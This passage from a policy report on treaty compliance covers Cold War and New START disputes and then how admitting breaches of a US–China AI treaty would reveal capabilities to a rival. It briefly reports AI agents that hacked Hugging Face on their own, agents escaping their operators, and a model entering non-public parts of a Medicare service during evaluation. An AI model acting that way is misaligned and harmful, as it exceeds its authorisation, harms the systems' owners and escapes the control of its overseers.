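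More detail would probably have made little difference to Russia, which knew what it had tested. It kept the missile after the private complaints, the public finding and Coats's explanation. The delay in accusing Russia publicly may have mattered more. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile, and by the end of the dispute Russia had deployed several battalions of them. An earlier public charge might have made deployment slightly more awkward. Krepon guesses that Russian generals had never accepted the treaty and wanted the missiles back. If so, an earlier charge would not have stopped them.

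The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, Russia suspended its own participation, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### The end of New START

Russia's first formal breach of New START came in 2022, when it refused to let the United States restart inspections that the two countries had agreed to stop during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia also called off a meeting of the treaty's commission. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying, but it did not accuse Russia of having more weapons than the treaty allowed.

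Three weeks later Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty but would keep to its limits. He cited American support for Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would not resume implementation unless that support ended and Britain and France joined arms control talks. The public finding may have influenced the timing, but Russia had stopped cooperating before the finding came out.

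Washington responded by withholding its own data, most treaty notifications and its missile test measurements, and by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. The State Department described these steps as proportionate, reversible and "intended to encourage" Russia to return to compliance, but Russia did not. Both countries now knew less about each other, and the next American accusation was weaker as a result. In January 2025 the State Department said only that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit on deployed warheads by a small number in 2024. Inspections would have given it a better chance of knowing whether Russia had. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) that with less information, intelligence estimates would have wider ranges and commanders would ask for more weapons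 to be safe.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for another year. Trump called it a "good idea" but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister then promised to respect the limits as long as the United States did. An American official denied that the two governments had any such understanding, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) on the treaty's expiry included complaints about American conduct under it.

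### Charges of secret nuclear tests

The day after New START expired, the State Department's senior arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion and repeated an older charge that Russia had done the same. Both countries deny it.

Ten months earlier, the State Department had been much more cautious. Its April 2025 report cited earlier findings that Russia had conducted "supercritical" tests, small explosions that produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. The report expressed concern about Chinese secrecy but identified no new problem. It did not mention a Chinese test, as The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* pointed out, although the test DiNanno described had supposedly taken place in June 2020. Officials released declassified details later in February, according to Associated Press'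 *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

This time the accuser made its charge before offering evidence, and the evidence has not persuaded outside experts. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that nobody had independently confirmed the charges and that seismic data from the day were inconclusive. Inspectors might settle the question, but they have no right to visit until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force. That cannot happen until the United States and China ratify the treaty and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, ratifies it again.

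The charges also supported the case for resuming American nuclear tests. Trump had called in 2025 for testing to resume "on an equal basis", and DiNanno suggested that the alleged Chinese tests had prompted this, KRDO reported. The accusation could be both true and convenient. Kimball argued that even a real Chinese test would not justify an American one, because other countries would probably follow.

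### What equal rivals gain by naming each other

Neither the United States nor Russia can expect the Security Council to punish the other, since both have a veto. Each can only withhold something from the other, usually the current treaty or the next one. Of the cases here, public naming preceded a return to compliance only with the Krasnoyarsk radar, where the breach had little military use and the Soviet leader badly wanted a new agreement. The 9M729 missile was militarily useful and already deployed, and by 2018 the United States was offering Russia nothing it wanted more.

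Allied support is a more dependable gain, although it seems to require evidence of a kind that allies can repeat. An American president who leaves a treaty with NATO's backing faces milder diplomatic consequences than one who leaves alone.

A public finding can also justify a departure that the accuser wanted anyway. The Diplomat (2018) suggested this was true of the INF withdrawal, noting that Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, had never seemed to like an arms control agreement. The treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests to be in danger, so the finding was needed more for political than legal reasons. The accused may benefit too. In Krepon's reading, the end of the treaty let generals in both countries pursue weapons that Reagan and Gorbachev had given up, while each government blamed the other. If so, public naming made it easier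 for both sides to leave the treaty.

The private commissions have a better record on ambiguous rules and late paperwork than on deliberate cheating. The disputes over Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729 each lasted about six years, and more meetings of technical experts would probably not have ended them sooner. But an accused government needs somewhere to make its first concession. Shevardnadze made his to Baker in private before he repeated it in Moscow. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) recommended keeping or recreating a forum like New START's for such talks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

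## What an admitted breach of an AI treaty would tell a rival

An AI treaty between the United States and China would probably work like the private commissions of the Cold War, in which each government could admit a breach only to its main rival. The Americans learned little new from the Soviet admission about missile launchers in 1976, but an admission about AI could show a rival how strong the other state has become and how soon it will be stronger.

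### What each breach would reveal

Current proposals for AI treaties suggest four kinds of breach. One is an undeclared or oversized training run. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a treaty that would require the United States and China to declare in advance every run above a set amount of computation and let monitors watch it.

A rival could learn a lot from the size and dates of a training run alone. In an invented example, a state admits to a run of 10²⁷ calculations that lasted 100 days. If its best chips each manage about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the run kept about 290,000 of them busy. A rival that had counted only 200,000 would learn that the state has more chips than the rival thought, or better ones. It would also learn that the state could power them all, and roughly when the new model was ready.

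A treaty might also restrict what models can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much advanced models would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing a model widely. If the treaty limited such abilities, a state that reported a model over the limit would reveal that it had the dangerous capability.

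A state that admitted to having a banned AI capability would then struggle to show that it had given the capability up. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Israel's figures for 2025 showed that it was back within its refrigerant limit, but a state that deletes a model has no such figures to offer and could have kept a copy. Its rival would probably believe that it had the capability and doubt that it had given it up.

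In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system does something its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions one that became public, in which 700 agents from the American company OpenAI, acting on their own, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Anyone who read about it learned that OpenAI's safeguards had failed and that its agents could work together well enough to break into a real company. A rival would learn both things from a confidential report of a similar incident.

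The remaining breach is an incomplete inventory of a state's AI chips. The supply of chips is finite, as Harack and colleagues note, so the more chips a state accounts for, the less it can do in secret. If a state admits leaving some out, a rival may suspect a hidden data centre. The state's officials may have miscounted, like Zambia's, but the rival cannot tell and will want to know where the chips are. Armed forces are unlikely to reveal this willingly, since a hacker could use the location even in peacetime.

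| Breach | What a rival learns from the admission | What the rival might do |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared or oversized training run | The state's chips, power supply, timing and ambition | Speed up its own programme |
| Model over a dangerous-capability limit | That the state has the capability, and that somebody can build it | Try to copy it, or prepare defences |
| Loss-of-control incident | Weak safeguards, and a system advanced enough to get past them | Look for the same weakness in order to exploit it |
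| Chips missing from an inventory | Possible hidden capacity | Search for the site, or tighten export controls |
| Too much of an ozone-depleting chemical | Old equipment or poor records | Very little |

From Israel's admission about its defence equipment, for example, its enemies could conclude only that some of its military cooling systems were old.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI inspections would reveal more than nuclear inspections do, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An inspector at a nuclear power station sees little of the country's conventional forces. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilians and soldiers use much the same systems, so anyone who checks one use will learn about the other. This argument applies most strongly to inspections of models and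 code. An admission that gave only a number would reveal less, though the example of the 290,000 chips suggests that a number can still be useful to a rival.

### When the confidential audience is the rival

In a treaty between two rivals, a government's confidential report goes to its rival, so confidentiality cannot keep the information from the state that would gain most from it.

The earlier inequality, which extended Kaplow and Shavell's model of confession, can include this danger. Let k be the capability leak, meaning the harm a state suffers when its rival learns about its strength or methods. The state confesses if

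r + qh − a + k ≤ p(s + h + k).

A breach reveals information about a state's capabilities to a rival whether the state confesses it or the rival catches it. Confessing still carries the greater risk of this leak, because telling the rival makes it certain, while a state that stays silent suffers it only if somebody discovers the breach, which has probability p.

The other figures are unchanged at r = 2, h = 5, q = 0.2, a = 1 and s = 10. All are invented, so the results are only an illustration.

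| Situation | Expected cost of confessing | The state confesses once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The breach gives nothing away (k = 0) | 2 | 0.13 |
| The rival hears the confession (k = 4) | 6 | 0.32 |
| A neutral secretariat hears it and passes on a quarter of the leak | 3 | 0.16 |
| A neutral secretariat hears it and passes on nothing | 2 | 0.11 |

With a leak of 4, a state will confess to its rival only if it thinks it has at least a 32 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 13 per cent when there is nothing to leak. The threshold would be 53 per cent if every confession became public, so keeping confessions from the public still helps. Keeping most of the secret from the rival as well lowers the threshold further, to 16 per cent.

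The last row of the table gives the lowest threshold, lower even than when the breach reveals nothing. A state with a valuable secret has more to lose from being caught, so it has more reason to confess to somebody who will keep the secret. But a rival is unlikely to accept a secretariat that tells it nothing, because the rival could not respond to a breach it had not heard about.

The assumption that confidentiality would cut the leak to a quarter is also optimistic, because a secretariat holding secrets about AI would be at least as attractive to spies as the inspection teams in Iraq that the CIA penetrated. The example also assumes that a rival learns as much from catching a state as from hearing its confession. If the rival learned only half as much from satellites, the threshold for confessing to the rival would rise slightly, to 35 per cent.

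### Better monitoring and better spying

Better detection raises p and so encourages confession, but Daley warns that it may also let a rival learn more. Daley's argument starts with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors would have had to visit because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each visit would also have been an opportunity to spy. The governments did not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

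Daley agrees with optimists that modern sensors can let governments check more while intruding less, but adds that software able to detect a forbidden training run can also draw conclusions from harmless-looking reports. An analyst might use a series of reports on total chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The analyst could combine these with satellite images and data on power consumption and recruitment. A state also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems might extract from data that the rival stores today.

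Like Coe and Vaynman, Daley sees a conflict between transparency and security, and he argues that AI turns it into a loop. A state that fears spying reports less. Its rival becomes less certain that it is complying, and opponents of the treaty at home use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis can speed up the loop because it helps the rival both detect cheating and gather intelligence.

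An honest confession could set off the same loop, though Daley does not discuss confession. A state that admits to a training run nobody had detected also proves that a state can evade the monitoring. Sceptics in the rival's legislature could cite a real example, and the confessing state might face more intrusive inspections than if it had kept quiet. It would have to weigh that risk when deciding whether to confess.

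The argument is persuasive about the direction of these effects, but Daley does not measure their size. Negotiators have sometimes found ways to provide evidence without revealing the secret, as with the INF Treaty's missile sensor. Daley wants AI monitoring to have a similar property, called "filterability", which would let the inspected state check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks. It is "conjecture", in Daley's word, whether a full system could resist a hostile government.

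### Proofs that disclose little

Researchers at Oxford and at RAND, an American research organisation, are more hopeful that a state could prove what it had done without revealing how. In one design by Harack and colleagues, a state trains its model on hardware that also produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the data that doesn't reveal them. The state later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and secured. The commitment shows that these are the original data. Software approved by both countries then tests the data, and only the result leaves the building.

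Parts of this already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the American company Anthropic demonstrated that organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on one another's private data without revealing the data. The demonstration relied on "confidential computing", a security feature of the newest AI chips. Harack thinks the feature is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns that it might be "foolhardy" to bet against the United States or China breaking it.

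A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of convincing somebody that a statement is true without showing them the data behind it, would require less trust in hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a secret language model of a declared design achieves a stated score at the task it was trained on. An auditor can check the proof with less computing power than the developer has. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the computation needed for such a proof does not depend on how long the training took, because the proof certifies the finished model rather than each training step.

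For the same reason, it would not show whether the state had exceeded a limit on computation. A rival could also learn something about the model's strength from the score. Proofs that cover every step of training come closer to what a treaty would need, but they are much harder to produce than proofs about a single output. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes them as prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an earlier judgement that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for large training runs, and that rivals should agree on a neutral cluster of computers instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system both sides trusted might one day do the checking.

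How soon these verification methods could be ready depends on money and political will. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection could start sooner. Governments would also need these, along with ordinary intelligence work, to find undeclared data centres, because a proof can cover only the computation that somebody submits for checking.

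These methods would help innocent states more than guilty ones. If the neutral data centre reports that a training run was within the limit, the rival learns almost nothing else. If it reports a run over the limit, the rival learns that the state has trained something larger than the treaty allows, which may be the fact it most wanted to know. The methods could still conceal the model, the code and the location of the chips, so they could make k smaller for a state that confesses, but k cannot reach zero as long as the rival hears about the breach.

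### Leading and trailing states

How much a confession reveals also depends on who is ahead. A leading state that admits to an unusually capable model tells its rival that such a model is possible, which may save the rival years of doubt about where to invest. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the pioneering work and using espionage to collect the results. A confession would give such a follower a useful hint without any need for espionage.

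A trailing state has different secrets. If it is closer to the leader than the leader thought, an admission removes the advantage of surprise and may provoke a reaction. If it is further behind, an admission may expose a bluff. Harack and colleagues mention this danger in connection with inspections. The trailing state may also gain more from the treaty as a whole. Daley argues that a state expecting a lasting and decisive lead has little reason to warn others of its progress, while its rival would welcome the warning.

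According to the inequality, a leader with a large leak of k = 10 would confess only if it thought the chance of detection was above 48 per cent. If a treaty relied on self-reporting, most reports might therefore come from the state that was behind, although the leader's breaches would usually matter more.

The difference between the two states depends on how long a lead lasts. Vaynman and Volpe expect the United States and China to reach major milestones at nearly the same time, and to be unsure how far ahead either is. If they are right, a secret about the most advanced models would lose most of its value within months, and the leader's k would be fairly small. If the first state to build a certain kind of AI could stay ahead for good, k would be enormous and the leader would not confess under any plausible penalty. Forecasts of how long a lead would last differ, and each government will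 act on its own forecast.

### Racing and sabotage

A rival that hears an alarming admission may conclude that the treaty has failed to restrain the other side and start an oversized run of its own to catch up. This could happen even if the admission was honest and the admitted run had ended. Carnegie and Carson described the same threat mechanism for nuclear weapons.

The rival could also try to stop the other programme by force. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another scheme for keeping the peace, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state deters the others from seeking sole dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. A state that confessed to an oversized training run would give its rival grounds for an attack, and if it said where the run took place, it would also give the rival a target.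 Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, power supplies and the researchers themselves among the possible targets.

A large attack seems unlikely. Mueller argues that great powers are relatively easy to deter from major wars because it is so obvious how much they would lose. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even AI that could outperform people at a wide range of tasks would not let one well-armed nuclear power disarm or conquer another. If so, a rival that hears about a powerful new model has less reason to panic.

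But Mueller also points out that leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Small attacks that the victim cannot trace are harder to deter, and a detailed confession would be most useful to a rival planning one. A state deciding how much to disclose therefore faces a conflict, because openness about its AI programme may calm a rival that fears the worst but can also help that rival plan an attack.

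### Reasons to confess to a rival

A confession may leak less than a government fears, because its rival may already know about the training run. Harack and colleagues note that inspections endanger no secrets if intelligence agencies have already discovered everything the inspectors would see. Likewise, if the rival already knows about the run, confessing to it endangers no secrets, so k disappears from both sides of the inequality and the threshold falls back to 13 per cent.

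Large training runs are hard to hide completely, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and companies often publish their results. For example, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 included results for an unreleased model. That model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers, and an earlier one scored 54.8 per cent (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Any foreign government could read this without a treaty. But it could not assume that military programmes were equally open, and a confession would still confirm what a rival had only suspected.

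Some governments may want their rivals to know how strong they are, because a secret capability cannot deter anybody and a trailing state may hope that others will stop treating it as backward. For these governments, k is negative. If such a state would gain 2 from being thought stronger, its expected loss from confessing falls to zero, and it would confess even if it had no chance of being caught. This would produce more admissions but not more compliance, because the state could break the rule and use the treaty body to announce the breach. It might also exaggerate, so a rival would need to check such a state's confession as carefully as a denial.

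Staying silent about a breach can also be dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in her essay in Kreps and colleagues, argues that uncertainty about what rivals can do leads to more miscalculation than the capabilities themselves. On this view, a rival that finds an undeclared data centre by satellite may imagine something worse than the truth, and a prompt admission could prevent that. Admission helps most when the truth is less frightening than the suspicion, and does little for a state that has built a much more powerful model than anyone expected.

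The strongest reason to tell a rival is a shared fear of accidents. An AI system that escapes its operators may spread through computers in both countries, and each government would rather hear about it early than protect every secret. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the proposed US–China channel for warnings about AI incidents requires only an acknowledgement of "shared vulnerabilities", not trust. In the inequality, a rival's help in containing the system would raise *a*, the value of the help that a confessing state receives. If *a* were 5 instead of 1, the threshold for confessing directly to the rival would fall from 32 per cent to 11 per cent.

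This reasoning applies mainly to loss-of-control incidents. A government that secretly orders an oversized training run expects to gain from it and doesn't want help stopping it. Even after an accident, the government has to reach someone on the other side. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, officials in Washington wanted to explain but could not get their Chinese counterparts to answer.

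## Reporting and disclosure rules for an AI agreement

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, but neither has promised to admit breaking any agreement. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the talks left out American export controls on AI chips. By 26 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

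### The incident channel

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed on the new name. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

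On 10 November, Bessent said that the US and Chinese governments would be able to alert each other quickly to serious incidents involving their own models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

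It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Bessent said in September that the two countries had established it, but in his November speech he said they were still establishing it, according to Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026). By 17 November neither government had announced a date. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That article doesn't mention a session of the dialogue, and no report of one seems to have appeared by early December.

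Trump and Xi disagreed in Shenzhen about rules for AI. Trump argued that rules might hold back innovation, and Xi wanted people to keep control of AI, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). A binding treaty therefore looks distant, though Trump may still want a hotline. In September the two governments had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The governments would need to agree in advance which channel to use if an AI system broke into a military network.

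### Warnings and admissions

A government can warn another about a danger without admitting that it broke a rule. If AI agents escape from an American company and spread to Chinese computers, the United States may warn China so that it can block the agents, or so that it knows nobody ordered an attack. The warning would not admit a breach, because no treaty forbids what happened.

Warnings also lose their value faster than admissions. A warning about escaped agents may be useless after a day, while an admission about an oversized training run may still be useful after a month. A warning system mainly needs someone available to take the call, but a system for admissions also needs rules about who judges the breach, who else is told and what the confessing state loses.

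The distinction no longer holds when an incident exposes a breach. If the escaped agents ran on a model that the government had secretly trained above a treaty limit, warning the rival would reveal the illegal run, so officials might delay while the agents spread. A treaty could promise not to punish a state for anything it disclosed in a prompt warning. But a state that expected inspectors to find its secret run could then report a minor incident to escape the penalty. It would be safer to protect only the warning itself and let the rival investigate the run by other means, though that might not reassure officials much.

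### The copying accusations

The United States had taken a very different approach to China two weeks before the summit. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, publicly accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among them. The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about it. China called the accusation "groundless".

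Diplomacy continued after the public charge, and Bessent proposed the alert system twelve days later, but the charge did not produce a correction. When scientists traced CFC-11 to eastern China, the government could respond by enforcing a ban it had already accepted. China had accepted no treaty rule against distillation, and the United States accused it only of knowing about the practice, a much weaker charge than ordering it. China could reject the charge without explaining anything to a treaty body.

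The accusation may have been meant partly for American legislators and companies. The case shows that two rivals can argue in public about one AI issue while talking in private about another. Arguing in public and talking in private about the same breach would probably be harder, as the US–Soviet disputes of Reagan's first term suggest.

### What companies disclose

AI companies have disclosed some of their own embarrassing incidents. OpenAI said that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. According to EconoTimes, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

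Company disclosures are poor evidence that states would admit to breaches, because a company in this position has reasons to speak that a cheating government lacks. The owner of the system may discover the intrusion and announce it first. Customers, investors and regulators may forgive an accident more easily than a cover-up, and the company can describe what it has repaired. A government that orders a secret training run has acted deliberately, may have no victim who will complain, and can classify the evidence.

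Governments will depend on companies for warnings, because a company will usually notice an incident in its own systems first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacked private-sector involvement. Unless each country requires its companies to report incidents to the government quickly, officials may not know about an incident in time to warn other countries, even with a working hotline.

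### What proposed treaties provide

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

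The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state must submit its code, data and plans in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. States must also register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and update the register at least every 90 days.

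This draft requires a state that discovers a run over the limits to halt it and report it to the treaty's technical body, whereas self-reporting is voluntary under paragraph 4 of the Montreal procedure. The clause suits a government that catches one of its own companies, but a government that ordered the run can hardly be said to have discovered it. The clause also sets no deadline for the report.

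The draft gives a government that has broken the rules little reason to confess. Its articles on training, inspections and disputes offer no reduced penalty for doing so. It also presumes that anyone who carries out an unauthorised training run over the limits is trying to build superintelligence. If such an attempt is under way or imminent, other states may respond with sabotage or military force as a last resort. A state that had already stopped its run could argue that the danger was over, but confessing would still be a considerable risk.

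Individuals get better treatment. The draft provides confidential and optionally anonymous channels for whistleblowers, forbids retaliation against them and promises them asylum.

A state that suspects a breach first notifies the accused state, the treaty's director-general and its Executive Council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The Council can then hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at another state's request. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours. It can face up to 20 challenge inspections a year, and both it and the accuser must approve the inspectors.

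These rules have a large gap. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The consensus rule would apparently also let the United States or China block a finding that it had broken the treaty. By contrast, a member of the Montreal committee is not allowed to help draft the recommendation on its own case.

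Inspectors may give the Council only information relevant to the treaty. But the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives. If either country reported its own violation to the technical body, the other would therefore receive the full report.

The same articles do not provide for publishing a breach. The clearest duty to publish applies much later, when a state takes forcible action against another's AI programme. The attacking state must then explain publicly what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop, either at the outset or as soon as security permits. The public might therefore first hear of a breach when one country disables another's data centre.

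Papers about verification mostly deal with how to detect a breach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* does not cover enforcement. Baker and colleagues would have states declare how they use their AI chips, with technology to protect the underlying secrets. They consider declarations of chip ownership less sensitive.

The Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* in November 2026. In it, Shih, Song and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Even with a perfect method, governments would still have to decide whom to tell about a failed check.

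Experience with weapons treaties suggests that reporting rules may be easier to agree on than deep inspections. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. New START scored 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82. They attribute the high scores to Washington and Moscow's equal ability to demand checks from each other. For AI, they expect reporting duties and checks triggered by specified events to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data. The scores depend on weights they chose, and a high score does not guarantee compliance, as the INF dispute shows.

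### Five arrangements compared

A treaty could let a state report its own breach only to its rival, or to a neutral secretariat that passes on only a verdict. It could require that the rival be told immediately and the report be published after a fixed delay. It could require an accuser to complain privately first, with the state named publicly only if the breach continues. Or it could require every breach to be published immediately.

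The table uses the earlier inequality to estimate roughly how high the chance of detection must be before a state would confess under each arrangement. The penalties are invented and are the same for every breach (r = 2, h = 5 and s = 10). An accounting error reveals no secrets, while a safety incident and a hidden training run each involve a capability leak of 4. Help is worth 5 after a safety incident if the rival hears the details, and 1 otherwise.

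Further assumptions are needed. A confidential report has a 20 per cent chance of leaking to the public, and delayed publication does half as much damage as immediate exposure. The secretariat passes on a quarter of the capability leak. Under the private-notice rule, a state that is caught stops the violation and avoids being named.

| Arrangement | Accounting error | Safety incident | Hidden training run |
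|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to the rival | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Secretariat passes on a verdict | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Rival hears now, public hears later | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Private notice, then naming | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Immediate publicity | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

For example, a state that confesses to a hidden run under the rule of delayed publication expects to lose 8: 2 from the penalty, 3 from publicity and 4 from a leak, less 1 for the help it receives. If inspectors catch it, it loses 19, so it confesses once the chance of detection exceeds 8/19, or 42 per cent.

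A low figure means that a state confesses readily, but the arrangement is not necessarily the best one, because the table leaves out what the rival can do with the report and what everyone else needs to know.

### Confidential reports to the rival

A private report to the rival country suits a safety incident because it gives the country in danger details it can act on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. For example, a government could describe how to recognise escaped AI agents without explaining how its company trained them.

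An accounting error is also fairly easy to handle this way. If a state finds that it left 5,000 chips out of its register, it can correct the figure in its next return and offer an inspection of the site. The inspection offer matters more than the state's explanation of the error, because the rival may still suspect a secret data centre.

A state that confidentially reports a hidden training run gives its secrets to the rival best able to use them. The reporting state avoids public embarrassment, but the rival can leak the report whenever that is convenient.

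Collusion could defeat the arrangement. If companies that want larger models put pressure on both governments, each government could quietly forgive the other's breaches. Neither would have a reason to complain, and everyone else, including allies and citizens, would still believe that the limits held.

### A secretariat that passes on only a verdict

A neutral secretariat could examine a hidden run and tell the rival only that the state had broken the limit and since stopped. In the table, this lowers the threshold for confessing from 32 per cent to 16. The confessing state gains most, because its rival does not learn its methods or the exact size of the run.

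The rival would have to trust the verdict with very little evidence. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on making their own assessments, so their draft gives both unfiltered information. If that expectation is right, neither country would accept a verdict on a breach that could threaten its security. Either might accept a verdict on a miscount, since the secretariat would only have to confirm that the corrected register was accurate.

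A verdict without details is nearly useless after a safety incident, because the rival needs to know which computers are at risk and how to protect them. It also cannot offer much help without this information. This is why the table shows states as slightly less willing to report an incident through a secretariat than directly to the rival.

Governments would also have to create the secretariat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an international AI agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China, partly because of American fears of Chinese espionage. Such an agency could not be neutral between the United States and China. The paper adds that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to settle its model inspection agreement, and that American drug companies lobbied against inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention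 in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. AI companies might well oppose inspections for the same reason.

### Publication after a delay

Delayed publication would make collusion between the two governments riskier, because voters and allies could eventually read the record. Legislators could also use it to judge whether the treaty had worked before renewing it.

The right delay before publication depends on how quickly a secret loses its value. If American and Chinese companies reach the same milestones within months of each other, the size of a two-year-old training run reveals little. The location of a data centre may remain useful to an enemy for a decade, so a published report would have to leave it out. An accounting error usually involves no secret, so there is little reason to delay publishing it.

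The treaty could also delay disclosure to the rival. That would reduce the leak from a hidden run much further, but the rival would find out too late to respond, and after a safety incident the delay could do serious harm.

Governments could defeat the arrangement by extending the delay each time publication came due. Delay also weakens deterrence, since the officials who ordered a breach may have left office before it becomes public. But their successors may be happy to publish, as the new governments in Russia and Syria were when they could blame the old ones.

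### Private notice followed by naming

A private notice rule gives the most protection to a state that has made an honest mistake. The accuser first sends its evidence to the state, which can correct its figures before anyone publicly accuses it of cheating. The notice period has to be long enough for the state to explain or correct the mistake. Zambia needed about eight months to explain its double counting of refrigerants, so the five days in the draft treaty might not be enough to recount chips across a large country.

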